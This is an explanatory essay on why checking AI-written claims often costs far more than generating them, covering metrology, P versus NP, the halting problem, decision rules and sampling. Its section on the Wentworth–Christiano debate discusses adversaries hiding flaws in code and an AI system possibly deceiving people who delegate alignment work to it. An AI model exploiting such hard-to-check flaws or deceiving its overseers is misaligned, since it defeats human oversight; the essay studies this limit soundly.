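# The cost of checking a claim compared with the cost of generating it, as a limit on relying on AI output

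## What does checking a claim consist of, and what does it cost?

A language model, a program that writes text in answer to a request, can produce a page in seconds for a cent or two. Checking whether the page is right can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to several years, and for some claims no method of checking exists. This gap limits how far people can rely on what AI models write, because when an answer would take too much time or money to check, they must either trust it or discard it. The limit is stricter for some kinds of claim than for others, and a single reply can contain both kinds.

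Take a hospital pharmacist who asks a model how much amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, to stock for the winter. The reply might contain these five claims:

- a line of code for the stock level at which to reorder, `reorder = mean * days + 2 * sd * days ** 0.5`, where `mean` and `sd` are the average and the standard deviation (the typical spread) of daily use, and `days` is the delivery time;
- a lemma, meaning a small mathematical result that supports a larger argument, which justifies the square root: if use on different days is independent and equally variable, the standard deviation over *n* days is √*n* times that of one day;
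- a citation to a journal article, as evidence that hospitals with this rule run out of drugs less often;
- a drug dose, 500 mg every eight hours for an adult;
- a forecast that the hospital will use 20% more amoxicillin this winter than last.

Anyone who can run a program can check the line of code by testing it on numbers whose answer they have worked out by hand. With an average of 40 packs a day, a standard deviation of 10 and a nine-day delivery, the right answer is 420 packs. Writing that test takes a few minutes and running it takes less than a second. Checking the lemma takes a little knowledge of statistics. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add up, so nine days have nine times the variance of one day and three times the standard deviation. A statistician can confirm this in a minute or two, but a pharmacist who last studied variance at university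 may need an afternoon. Software can do part of this work. Cunningham (2025) points out in *LLM verification* that programmers already check AI-written code with test programs, and mathematicians check AI-written proofs with Lean, a proof assistant in which people write proofs so that a computer can check every step.

The citation takes longer to check. A database search shows within a minute whether the article exists, but reading it to see whether it supports the claim takes perhaps half an hour, and the reader has to know how to judge a study. The pharmacist can check the dose almost at once in a formulary, the standard reference for drug doses. Whether 500 mg suits a particular patient, who may have weak kidneys or a penicillin allergy, depends on that patient's record. Nobody can check the forecast until spring, several months away, when adding up the packs that the hospital dispensed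 will take an hour.

The generation cost of the reply is the money, time or computation it took to produce, here about a cent and a few seconds. The verification cost is what it takes to find out, to a stated degree of confidence, whether an output is correct, and it differs for each of the five claims. The verifier is whatever does the checking, such as a person, a program, an experiment or another AI model. It judges a claim against the ground truth, which is the fact, record or outcome that settles whether the claim is correct. The ground truth is the text of the article for the citation and the winter's dispensing records for the forecast.

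The ground truth for the dose is what the drug does to patients, which a pharmacist with a formulary doesn't observe. The formulary entry is a proxy, something easy to measure that people use instead of the ground truth. It is a good proxy because its editors drew on clinical evidence. People also use much worse ones, such as the confident tone of a reply, or the existence of a cited article rather than what it reports.

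Checks can be wrong. Suppose the model had left out the square root and written `2 * sd * days`. A test with a one-day delivery would pass the faulty line, because the square root of one is one and both versions give 60 packs. Passing a wrong output is called a false accept. Failing a correct output is called a false reject. For example, with a seven-day delivery the correct line gives 332.9 packs, and a test that requires the whole number 333 would fail it.

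### The parts of verification cost

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes checking a scientific argument as finding its central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering the author's unstated assumptions and confirming that the evidence supports the claims. The author structures the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Checking the pharmacist's reply requires understanding the claim, access to the ground truth, expertise, labour or computation, and time, and the check itself can be wrong.

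A verifier must first understand the output, and its length is a poor guide to how long that takes. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) note in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief response may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, whereas a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. The lemma's algebra, for example, is short and correct, but it assumes that use on one day is independent of use on the next. Infections spread from person to person, so busy days cluster, and the hospital needs a larger reserve than the formula gives. A verifier could check every step of the proof and still miss this mistake by overlooking the word "independent".

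Looking up the facts can cost more than reasoning about them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had seven AI models write false news articles, then had an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, fact-check them using web search. An article cost 1.45 cents on average to generate and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up 11.46 cents of the checking cost. The researchers estimated the rest from the length of the agent's transcripts, so the figures are approximate. They also exclude anything that a public web search cannot reach, such as the pharmacist's article, which may be behind a publisher's paywall, or the dispensing records, which only the hospital holds.

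The effort needed to check a claim depends on the checker's expertise as well as on the claim. A claim that an expert assesses in minutes may take a novice days, as Celik and Al-Hashimi observe, and a researcher from another field may not be competent to assess it at all.

The labour or computation needed to check a claim varies widely. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes automatic tests for AI-written optimisation models, which are mathematical descriptions of planning problems. A full set of tests takes 0.014 seconds on one processor core, about a thousandth of what it takes to generate the model. Citation checkers cost more. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), tools that follow fixed rules check an entry for a fraction of a cent, one call to a language model costs cents, and agents cost two to five times more than that without a proportional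 gain in accuracy. Proofs can take far more work to check. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a question about AdaBoost, a method for combining many weak classifiers into a strong one. The verification prompts alone took the model twelve and a half hours, and its critiques still missed some errors. The researchers concluded that AI had mostly moved human effort from generating arguments to verifying them.

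Waiting is the part that money shortens least. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build it into a formula for the cost to verify a task:

*cost to verify* = *w*(*S*) × *t* / *S*

Here *t* is the time until the outcome is known, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for an investment. *S* is the verifier's experience, and *w*(*S*) is the wage for that experience. Experience divides the delay, because an expert can often judge how something will turn out before it does, but it also raises the wage. If the wage rises faster than experience, hiring a more experienced verifier makes the check faster but more expensive.

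The formula multiplies the whole delay by the wage because Catalini and colleagues count the time during which somebody remains liable for an undetected error. That fits an investor better than the pharmacist, who does no work on the forecast between November and spring. The pharmacist loses by having to place orders before learning whether the forecast was right. The formula also has no term for access to the ground truth, or for the chance that the check is wrong.

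Any measure of the effort of checking should include the chance of missing an error, because a quick check that misses errors may save less effort than it appears to. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who verified AI answers using the whole source document, passages that a search tool had picked out, or an AI-written explanation. Both aids made people faster and left their confidence high, but those who read the explanations relied more on the AI answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones.

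Adding more checks rejects more wrong claims, but also more right ones. Suppose a claim must pass three independent checks, and each check passes 30% of wrong claims and 95% of right ones. Only 2.7% of wrong claims then pass all three, but so do only 86% of right claims, which means about one right claim in seven is rejected. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives the same trade-off for a person who questions a model about its claim, where the number of checks must be high enough to meet a target for false accepts and low enough to meet a target for accepting true claims.

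### What "verified" means

*2.44 verification*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines verification in the science of measurement as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". The result therefore depends on which requirements are specified. The pharmacist's line of code meets a requirement to compute the textbook formula but not a requirement to keep the hospital supplied during an outbreak. According to the same entry, not every verification is a validation, which in metrology also requires that the specified requirements suit the intended use.

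Verification also comes in degrees. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, discusses how inspectors decide whether an object such as a gauge block, a metal piece of precise length, is within permitted limits. The block conforms if its true length is within the limits, but the inspector has only a measurement with some uncertainty, so a block near a limit may be wrongly accepted or rejected. Accepting only blocks that measure well inside the limits reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

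Checking may confirm claims about the natural world only to a modest degree. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a computer model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed and different models can yield the same results. Agreement between prediction and observation only partially confirms a model. Their argument applies to the method behind the pharmacist's forecast. If use rises by 20%, the forecast was correct, but a poor method could have produced the same number by luck.

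### Why a false sentence costs no more than a true one

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Each cycle takes about the same amount of computation whichever token is picked. "500 mg every eight hours" and "500 mg every two hours" are the same length, so they take about the same computation to produce, although the first is a standard dose and the second is four times as much. The basic cycle doesn't check the text against the facts. Further training makes correct answers more likely, and a model that searches the web or reasons at length before it answers can catch some of its own errors, but this takes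 more computation. According to Ma, generation produces plausible text, and verification has to check whether it is reliable.

Human authors used to need expertise, data and months of work to write a plausible scientific paper. Ma argues that this effort acted as a rough filter on unreliable work. The existence of a paper was therefore some evidence that it was reliable, whereas the existence of a page of AI text is almost none.

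### Why the ratio of the two costs matters more now

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at which AI models reached a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower overall fall of five- to tenfold a year, and Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

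The cost of expert reading has not fallen in the same way. A pharmacist needs about as long to read a trial report as five years ago, and an hour of the pharmacist's time costs no less. If an answer costs one cent to generate and takes a specialist ten minutes to check at $60 an hour, checking accounts for $10 of the $10.01 total. After a year of generation prices falling at Epoch AI's rate, the ratio of verification cost to generation cost rises from 1,000 to 13,000, but a checked answer is less than one cent cheaper. The same spending on generation now produces thirteen times as many answers, while the specialist can still check only six an hour.

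AI verifiers also get cheaper, which weakens this argument wherever a model can do the checking. Based on the costs that Huang and colleagues report, if the price of running the models fell 13-fold and the price of web searches stayed the same, checking one of their articles would cost about 12 cents instead of 18, while generating it would cost 0.11 cents. The ratio of checking cost to generating cost would rise from 12 to about 107. It already varies that widely between the models in their comparison, from 3.6 for the most expensive generator to 169 for the cheapest.

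In office work, AI drafting can shift time from writing to checking. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) reports a small trial with assessors of damaged medical devices. With AI drafting, they spent half as long on writing and twice as long on the final review. Total working time still fell by 30%, because the review had been a small part of the job. The trial compared only three reports with three others, so these figures are rough.

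For the pharmacist's five claims, rough estimates look like this:

| Claim | Type of check | Typical cost | Delay | What remains uncertain after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of code | Run it on inputs with known answers | A few minutes to write the test; almost nothing to run it | Under a second | Inputs that nobody tried; whether the formula suits an outbreak |
| Lemma | Read the proof, or write it out for a proof assistant | Minutes for a statistician, an afternoon for a novice | None beyond the work itself | Whether use on different days really is independent |
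| Citation | Find the article, then read it | Up to a few cents for software to confirm that it exists; half an hour for a trained reader to judge its support | Minutes, or days if a library has to order it | Whether the article's own findings are right |
| Drug dose | Look it up in a formulary and compare it with the patient's record | A few minutes of a pharmacist's time | Minutes for the lookup; days to see the effect on the patient | Whether this patient will respond as others have |
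| Forecast | Count the packs dispensed by the end of winter | About an hour of work | Several months | Whether the method was sound or the forecast was lucky |

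## Is checking always easier than generating?

Factorisation is the usual example of a problem whose answer is hard to find and easy to check. Trial division finds the two prime factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, until one leaves no remainder. This takes 23 divisions, because the first prime that works is the 23rd, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

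The gap widens quickly as numbers get longer, because every two extra digits multiply the work of trial division by nearly ten. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, a challenge number with 270 decimal digits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used the AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The software uses much faster methods than trial division, but the job still took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of roughly 1,100 GPUs over that time. The GPUs were otherwise idle, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

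*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which have 135 digits each. A laptop can multiply them in less than a millionth of a second. Since 30 GPU-years is about 950 million seconds, finding the factors took roughly a thousand trillion times as much computing time as checking them. The multiplication confirms the factors however Weis found them, so nobody has to trust him, Claude or the software. It doesn't confirm that the search took ten days or 30 GPU-years, which a reader could check only against records of the computation.

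The gap is even wider for longer numbers. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that a 2,048-bit number of the kind commonly used for encryption would take about 35 billion times as much work to factor as RSA-896. Multiplying its two factors would take only about five times as much work as multiplying those of RSA-896.

### P and NP

Computer scientists compare problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input, *n*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of *n* steps, such as *n*³. For an input of length 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which take a thousandth of a second on a computer that does a billion steps a second. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

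P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is easy to check. Under the standard definition, given in *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions*, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time test *R* such that the answer for an input *x* is "yes" exactly when *R*(*x*, *w*) succeeds for some short string *w*, called a witness. For the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", the witness is 83, and the test divides 8,051 by 83. The definition does not limit the work needed to find the witness.

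Every problem in P is also in NP, because the test can ignore the witness and solve the problem from scratch. Nobody knows whether NP contains anything more, or whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. This is the P versus NP problem. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) traces the idea to a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that could find a proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps. Gödel wrote that such a machine could take over mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions. 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) reported that the problem was still open in late November 2026, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That result means that certain polynomials cannot be computed by any efficient sequence of additions and multiplications.

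Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved this, or that factoring is hard. A clever method can make a problem much easier than it looked. For example, someone who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97, without any trial division. *Respect the P v NP Problem* points out that proving P and NP differ requires ruling out every possible fast algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of.

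Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that checking is easier than generating in general. By definition, NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. The proof would show that some of those problems are hard to solve, but it would imply nothing about a request whose answer is hard to check.

### Showing that something exists and showing that nothing does

Suppose a security researcher reports a security hole in a program and supplies the input that triggers it. The developer can confirm the report by running the program on that input. To confirm by testing that the program has no security holes, the developer would have to try every possible input. If the program reads just 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, and trying a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

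Suppose a model outputs a round trip through 20 towns with a stated length of 600 km. A driver can check the length by adding up 20 distances. Checking that the trip is the shortest possible is harder, because there are about 61 quadrillion alternatives to rule out. Good software can rule out huge numbers of them at once and handles 20 towns easily, but no known method can do the check in polynomial time as the number of towns grows.

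The class coNP contains the problems for which a "no" is easy to check. One example is "Does this program handle every 100-bit input correctly?", because a single failing input proves the answer is "no". Nobody knows a general way to give short, easily checked evidence for "yes", and most computer scientists suspect there isn't one. If they are right, some true claims about all cases have no short proof.

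Many claims about all cases are still easy to check, because a short argument covers every case. For example, to check that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 80, one can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051, then confirm with eight small divisions that 83 and 97 are prime. This is enough because a number has only one factorisation into primes, and it avoids 22 divisions, one for each prime up to 79. The shortest road between two towns is also quick to find and confirm, unlike the shortest round trip through twenty. And a proof of a few lines establishes the pharmacist's lemma about the square root for any number of days.

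Checking can also be hard and still be easier than finding. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* compares the two for reductions, which are programs that translate every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Checking that a proposed translation works for all inputs of a given length is at least as hard as any problem in coNP, even when both problems are defined by simple logic circuits. Deciding whether a correct translation exists is one level higher in the standard ranking of problems by difficulty, and most computer scientists expect that level to be strictly harder.

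For some questions, no method of checking works in every case, however long the verifier is willing to wait. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly every time. Suppose that one could, and call it *H*. A programmer could then write another program, *D*, that reads the text of any program and uses *H* to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. *D* then does the opposite, running forever if *H* predicts stopping and stopping if *H* predicts running forever. When *D* is given its own text, *H*'s prediction about *D* is wrong, so *H* can't exist.

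If a program stops, running it will eventually confirm that. While it is still running, there is no general way to tell whether it will finish later or run forever. Similarly, according to *P vs. NP for Dummies*, someone who has not yet found a proof has no general way to tell whether none exists or the search was too short. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* connects the two results. If some set of axioms were enough to prove every true statement, a computer could determine whether any given program stops by listing all the proofs until it reached one that settled the question. Turing showed that no computer can do this for every program.

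### Wentworth's argument and Christiano's reply

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the halting problem to argue that checking is not easier than generating in general. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. He thinks people believe the opposite because they have in mind equations and passwords, whose answers happen to be easy to check.

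RSA-896 illustrates his point. Its creator chose two large primes and multiplied them, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Anyone given only the 270-digit number and the claim that it was a product of exactly two primes had no known way to check the claim except by factoring the number.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) extends the argument to ordinary purchases. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, a water bottle or the refrigerator, he would usually find it worse than it could be, in ways he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know what to look for when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. Contracted code has the same problem. A customer who receives a large piece of code needs to know whether it does the job and whether it has security holes. Software can prove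 such things, but the customer must first specify exactly what the code should do, which can take as much work as writing the code. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI models to have this problem too, and to accept work that is bad in ways they don't notice.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, had answered the halting example in an earlier exchange. He compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that stops might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The customer can reject that program and ask for another. A verifier only needs a method that works on some programs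 that would do the job, not on every program.

Christiano argued that the remaining hard cases are hard almost entirely because an adversary can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. Even then, a second AI model can search for the flaw, and a person can usually confirm it once somebody points it out. He looked at entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking code with a hidden malicious effect, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after an explanation.

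Wentworth was less hopeful about asking again, because an adversary looks for outputs that will fool the checker. He also argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty. He added that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

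They also disagreed about the evidence. Wentworth said that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so the lack of known examples shows little. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the ground truth is available. For example, if a developer can't follow an argument that a program is vulnerable, the person making it can attack the program and show the result.

A commenter split the dispute into two claims. The first is that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and the second is that finding a noteworthy example, such as a bug, is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. The claims are compatible, and the commenter thought both were probably true. Wentworth's halting example supports the first, and Christiano's hidden flaws support the second. But confirming individual flaws doesn't show that there are no others. Another participant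 objected that a model can keep reporting bugs and a developer can keep fixing them without either establishing that the code is correct.

### Which requests each argument fits

Christiano's reply works if the user can accept a different answer. Many programs do the same job, so a developer can insist on one that is easy to follow. But a user who needs to know whether a particular contract is enforceable, or whether a given number is the product of two primes, can't choose an easier question.

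The user also has to notice that an answer is unclear. The buyer of a mediocre refrigerator never thinks of sending it back, because nothing about it looks doubtful. And when the model can't do the task, each new attempt is another chance to accept a wrong answer. Suppose that every attempt is wrong, the user catches 95% of wrong answers, and the user's mistakes are independent. If the user asks again after each rejection, the chance of accepting a wrong answer within twenty attempts is 64%.

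Wentworth's argument requires flaws that are both hard to see and serious enough to outweigh what the user gains by delegating. Commenters on his 2024 post replied that they can tell whether a chair is comfortable or a bottle is watertight, although they couldn't make either. One added that hidden defects in a refrigerator don't show that building a better one would be easier than spotting them. This is a fair objection to the examples of bought goods, which show that checking is often not easy, but don't show that it is harder than making. Wentworth's case is stronger where missing a single flaw would be disastrous. He answered that if people's survival depends on one property of an AI system that is hard to check, such as whether it is deceiving them, successfully checking its other properties doesn't make delegation safe.

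The distinction between P and NP doesn't help with choosing a refrigerator. Another commenter pointed out that "which refrigerator is best for me?" isn't a computational problem, because nobody can write down a test that the right answer would pass, so more computing power wouldn't help. Requests to a model for a career plan or a company strategy often lack such a test too, and Wentworth's worry applies to them even without an adversary.

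Many other requests come in two versions, one that Christiano's reply fits and one that is closer to Wentworth's argument:

| Request for one instance | How to check the answer | Request about all cases | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a bug in this program | Run the program on the input that triggers it | Confirm that this program has no bugs | Cover every input, by a proof if one is available |
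| Plan a round trip of under 600 km | Add up the distances | Find the shortest round trip | Rule out every other round trip |
| Find a trial in which this drug damaged the liver | Read the trial | Confirm that no trial has found liver damage | Search all the trials, including unpublished ones |
| Find a clause that lets us cancel this contract | Read the clause | Confirm that nothing in the contract stops us from cancelling | Read the whole contract |

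The problem is mildest in the last row because a contract has a fixed length. A lawyer can read all forty pages in an afternoon, but nobody can be sure of having found every unpublished trial.

### When checking costs as much as generating, or more

If a question has only one right answer, someone who knows how to work it out can check a proposed answer by working it out themselves and comparing the two. For that person, checking never takes much more work than producing the answer would have. Checking addition takes about as much work as doing it. Adding two 50-digit numbers by hand takes 50 column additions, and so does checking the sum. The checker has to read every digit of both numbers, because changing any one of them changes the sum.

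An old shortcut makes each step of checking a sum easier but misses some errors. It replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeated until one digit is left. For 4,738 + 2,659 = 7,397, the two numbers on the left each reduce to 4, and the total reduces to 8, which matches 4 + 4. If someone swaps two digits and writes 7,937, that also reduces to 8, so the wrong total passes the check.

Some common requests to language models resemble addition, in that checking the answer means repeating much of the work. Checking a transcript of a one-hour recording requires listening to the full hour, and checking that a summary leaves out nothing important requires reading the whole document. The model may have produced either for a few cents, but a user who checks it in full saves only the typing or drafting.

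Refuting a false claim often takes far more effort than making it. In 2013, the Italian software developer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, which is now known as Brandolini's law. It is an adage rather than a measurement, but Huang and colleagues found a similar ratio, 12-fold, for false news articles.

Suppose the model tells the pharmacist, in nine or ten words, that most European hospitals abandoned this reorder rule after 2015. To refute this, someone would have to decide what counts as abandoning a rule, then find out what a large sample of hospitals did in 2015 and what they do now. Few hospitals publish that information. The claim that no hospital has ever run out of drugs under this rule is just as short, but one counterexample refutes it. Brandolini's law therefore applies better to claims about proportions,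 and to claims that something exists somewhere, than to claims that something never happens.

The pharmacist can set aside the claim about European hospitals without refuting it, though. It takes a minute to ask the model for the survey behind the claim, and if no survey turns up, the pharmacist can leave the claim out of the decision. This is Christiano's advice to reject and ask again. But if the claim was true, the pharmacist has ignored a useful warning. Rejecting a claim also doesn't help a health ministry that has to convince people who already believe a false one, because the ministry still has to refute it.

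## When is a check worth its cost, and do people make the checks that are?

Somebody who receives a claim from an AI model can check it, use it unchecked or leave it out. The check costs the same whether the claim is right or wrong, but it saves money only if the claim is wrong and the check catches the mistake. It is therefore worth making when

*error rate* × *catch rate* × *loss from an undetected error* > *cost of the check*

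The error rate is the share of claims of that kind that are wrong, and the catch rate is the share of wrong claims that the check rejects.

Suppose 5% of claims are false, and a check catches 90% of the false ones and costs $40, about forty minutes of a specialist's time. If using a false claim costs $500, the check saves 5% × 90% × $500 = $22.50 on average, so it isn't worth making. If using a false claim costs $2,000, the check saves $90 on average and is worth making. The check breaks even when using a false claim costs about $889.

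The rule leaves out the cost of rejecting true claims. If the check rejects 2% of true claims and replacing a rejected claim costs $100, each check costs $1.90 more on average, which changes neither answer. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $200,000 like a certain loss of $2,000. If losing $200,000 would bankrupt a small pharmacy, it has good reason to pay more for a check than the rule allows.

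An average error rate can hide large differences between claims. Suppose a fifth of the claims are citations, 20% of which are wrong, and only 1% of the other claims are wrong. The overall error rate is still about 5%. If an uncaught error costs $500, checking every claim costs more than it saves. But each check costs $40, and it saves an average of $90 on a citation and $4.50 on any other claim, so the user does best to check only the citations.

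As models become more accurate, some checks stop being worth their cost. If an uncaught error costs $2,000, a $40 check that catches nine in ten false claims is worth making at a 5% error rate. At a 2% error rate it saves an average of only $36 per claim, so a user who follows the rule drops it. The user's average cost per claim falls from $50 to $40, but the share of claims that are uncaught errors rises fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%.

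### Checking compared with doing the work oneself

Checking an AI answer can be worthwhile even when using AI isn't, because the user may be able to do the work for less without AI. Suppose a specialist can answer a question unaided for $60 of working time and gets 2% of answers wrong, at a loss of $2,000 each. Including those losses, each answer costs $100 on average. With AI, the specialist pays a cent for the answer and $40 for the check, loses an average of $10 to errors the check misses, and spends about $6 redoing rejected answers, for a total of about $56. If the check costs $90 instead, because the specialist has to reconstruct the reasoning, the total rises to about $106 and the specialist does better without AI.

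In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey defines the net gain from AI as the time saved on a draft minus the time spent making sure it can be trusted. He contrasts two studies. In one, an AI assistant raised productivity in customer support by about 14%, in standardised work where a good answer is easy to recognise. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI.

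The programmers were 16 open-source developers in a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly selected which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had slowed them down. People who misjudge their own time this badly can't apply the second comparison reliably. The slowdown is probably out of date, since METR reported in early 2026 that newer tools were probably making developers faster. METR added that it could no longer measure this well because many developers refused to do some tasks without AI.

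### What a pass is worth

Passing the same check lowers the chance that a claim is false from 5% to about 0.5%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false. The check catches 45 of these and passes 5. It also rejects 2% of the 950 true claims, which is 19, and passes the other 931. So 936 claims pass, of which 5 are false. Of the 64 claims that fail, 19 are true, so if a user discards every rejected claim, about 30% of the discarded claims are true.

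This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence from its probability before and the reliability of the evidence. For a claim that has passed a check, the rule is

*P*(false | pass) = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

where *e* is the error rate, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false reject rate. The result depends heavily on how many claims were true to begin with. With the same check, which passes 10% of false claims and 98% of true ones:

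| Share of claims that are true before the check | Share of passed claims that are false |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 1% | 91% |

A check that works well on routine answers can therefore be nearly useless for picking out a rare discovery. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study this problem in systems that search for new knowledge. An AI model generates candidates, such as proofs or molecules, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and developers retrain the model on the ones it accepts. The share of newly accepted results that are false is approximately

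*δU* / (*rM* + *δU*)

Here *δ* is the false accept rate, *U* the share of candidates that are invalid, *r* the share of valid new results that the verifier accepts, and *M* the share of candidates that are both valid and new. Candidates that repeat a known result count towards neither *U* nor *M*.

The system finds the easy results first, so *M* falls as it makes progress. If the verifier doesn't improve and the model keeps producing as many invalid candidates, a growing share of the results the verifier accepts is false. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Suppose users will tolerate one false result in twenty. If 1% of candidates are valid and new and the rest are invalid, the verifier can pass no more than about one in 1,900 invalid candidates. If the share of valid new candidates falls to 0.1%, the limit is about one in 19,000. Systems that search for proofs largely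 avoid the trap, because a proof assistant accepts almost no invalid proofs.

Retraining can make the problem worse, because a model trained on a false result that the verifier accepted may produce that result and similar ones more often.

When checking is the main expense, it also limits how many discoveries a budget can buy, however cheap generation becomes. If a candidate costs one cent to generate and $40 to check, $4,001 pays for 100 candidates. If 1% of them are valid and new, the check above will accept about one real discovery and ten false ones. Avestimehr and colleagues derive this limit for a system that checks everything it generates. A system that first ranks the candidates and checks only the most promising can do better if the ranking is informative.

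### Checking a sample

When checking every claim would take too much work, checking a random sample can estimate how many are wrong. If 1% of a large batch of claims were false, the chance that 300 random ones would all be correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if somebody checks 300 and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the batch's error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 checks with no errors.

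Checking 300 claims from a batch of 10,000 at $40 each costs $12,000, compared with $400,000 for checking them all. The sample doesn't identify which of the other 9,700 claims are false, and nearly a hundred could be, but it can settle whether to go on checking. If 1% of claims are false and an undetected error costs $2,000, each further check saves at most $18 on average, so it isn't worth $40. If an undetected error costs $10,000, each check could save up to $90 on average, so checking the rest might still be worthwhile.

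The calculation assumes the checks are perfect and the sample is random. If the checks miss one error in ten, 300 passes show only that the error rate is below about 1.1%. The result applies only to the batch the sample came from. A hospital that spot-checks a model's answers about common antibiotics learns little about the model's answers on rare cancers, or about a newer model's answers.

### When somebody else bears the loss

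The decision rule includes the whole loss from an undetected error, but whoever decides whether to check may bear only part of it. Suppose a firm sells AI-written reports, a false claim in one costs $2,000, and customers bear 80% of this. The $40 check would prevent an average loss of $90, but only $18 of that would fall on the firm, so the firm skips the check.

This problem is central to Catalini and colleagues' model of an economy in which AI does a growing share of the work. They rank tasks from easiest to hardest to automate and give each one two costs. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it depends on how long the outcome takes to appear and on the verifier's experience and wage, as in the formula in the first section. Firms automate a task if AI can do it for less than the human wage, and people can afford to verify it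 if verification costs less than a fixed budget.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. If the shares are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. Catalini and colleagues note that the gap can understate the problem, because some of the tasks that people can afford to verify may be ones that AI can't yet do cheaply. If those tasks make up 15 of the 40 points, only 25% of all tasks are both automated and affordable to verify, and AI does another 45% that people can't afford to verify.

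The two costs divide tasks into four zones. In the pharmacist's hospital, they might look like this:

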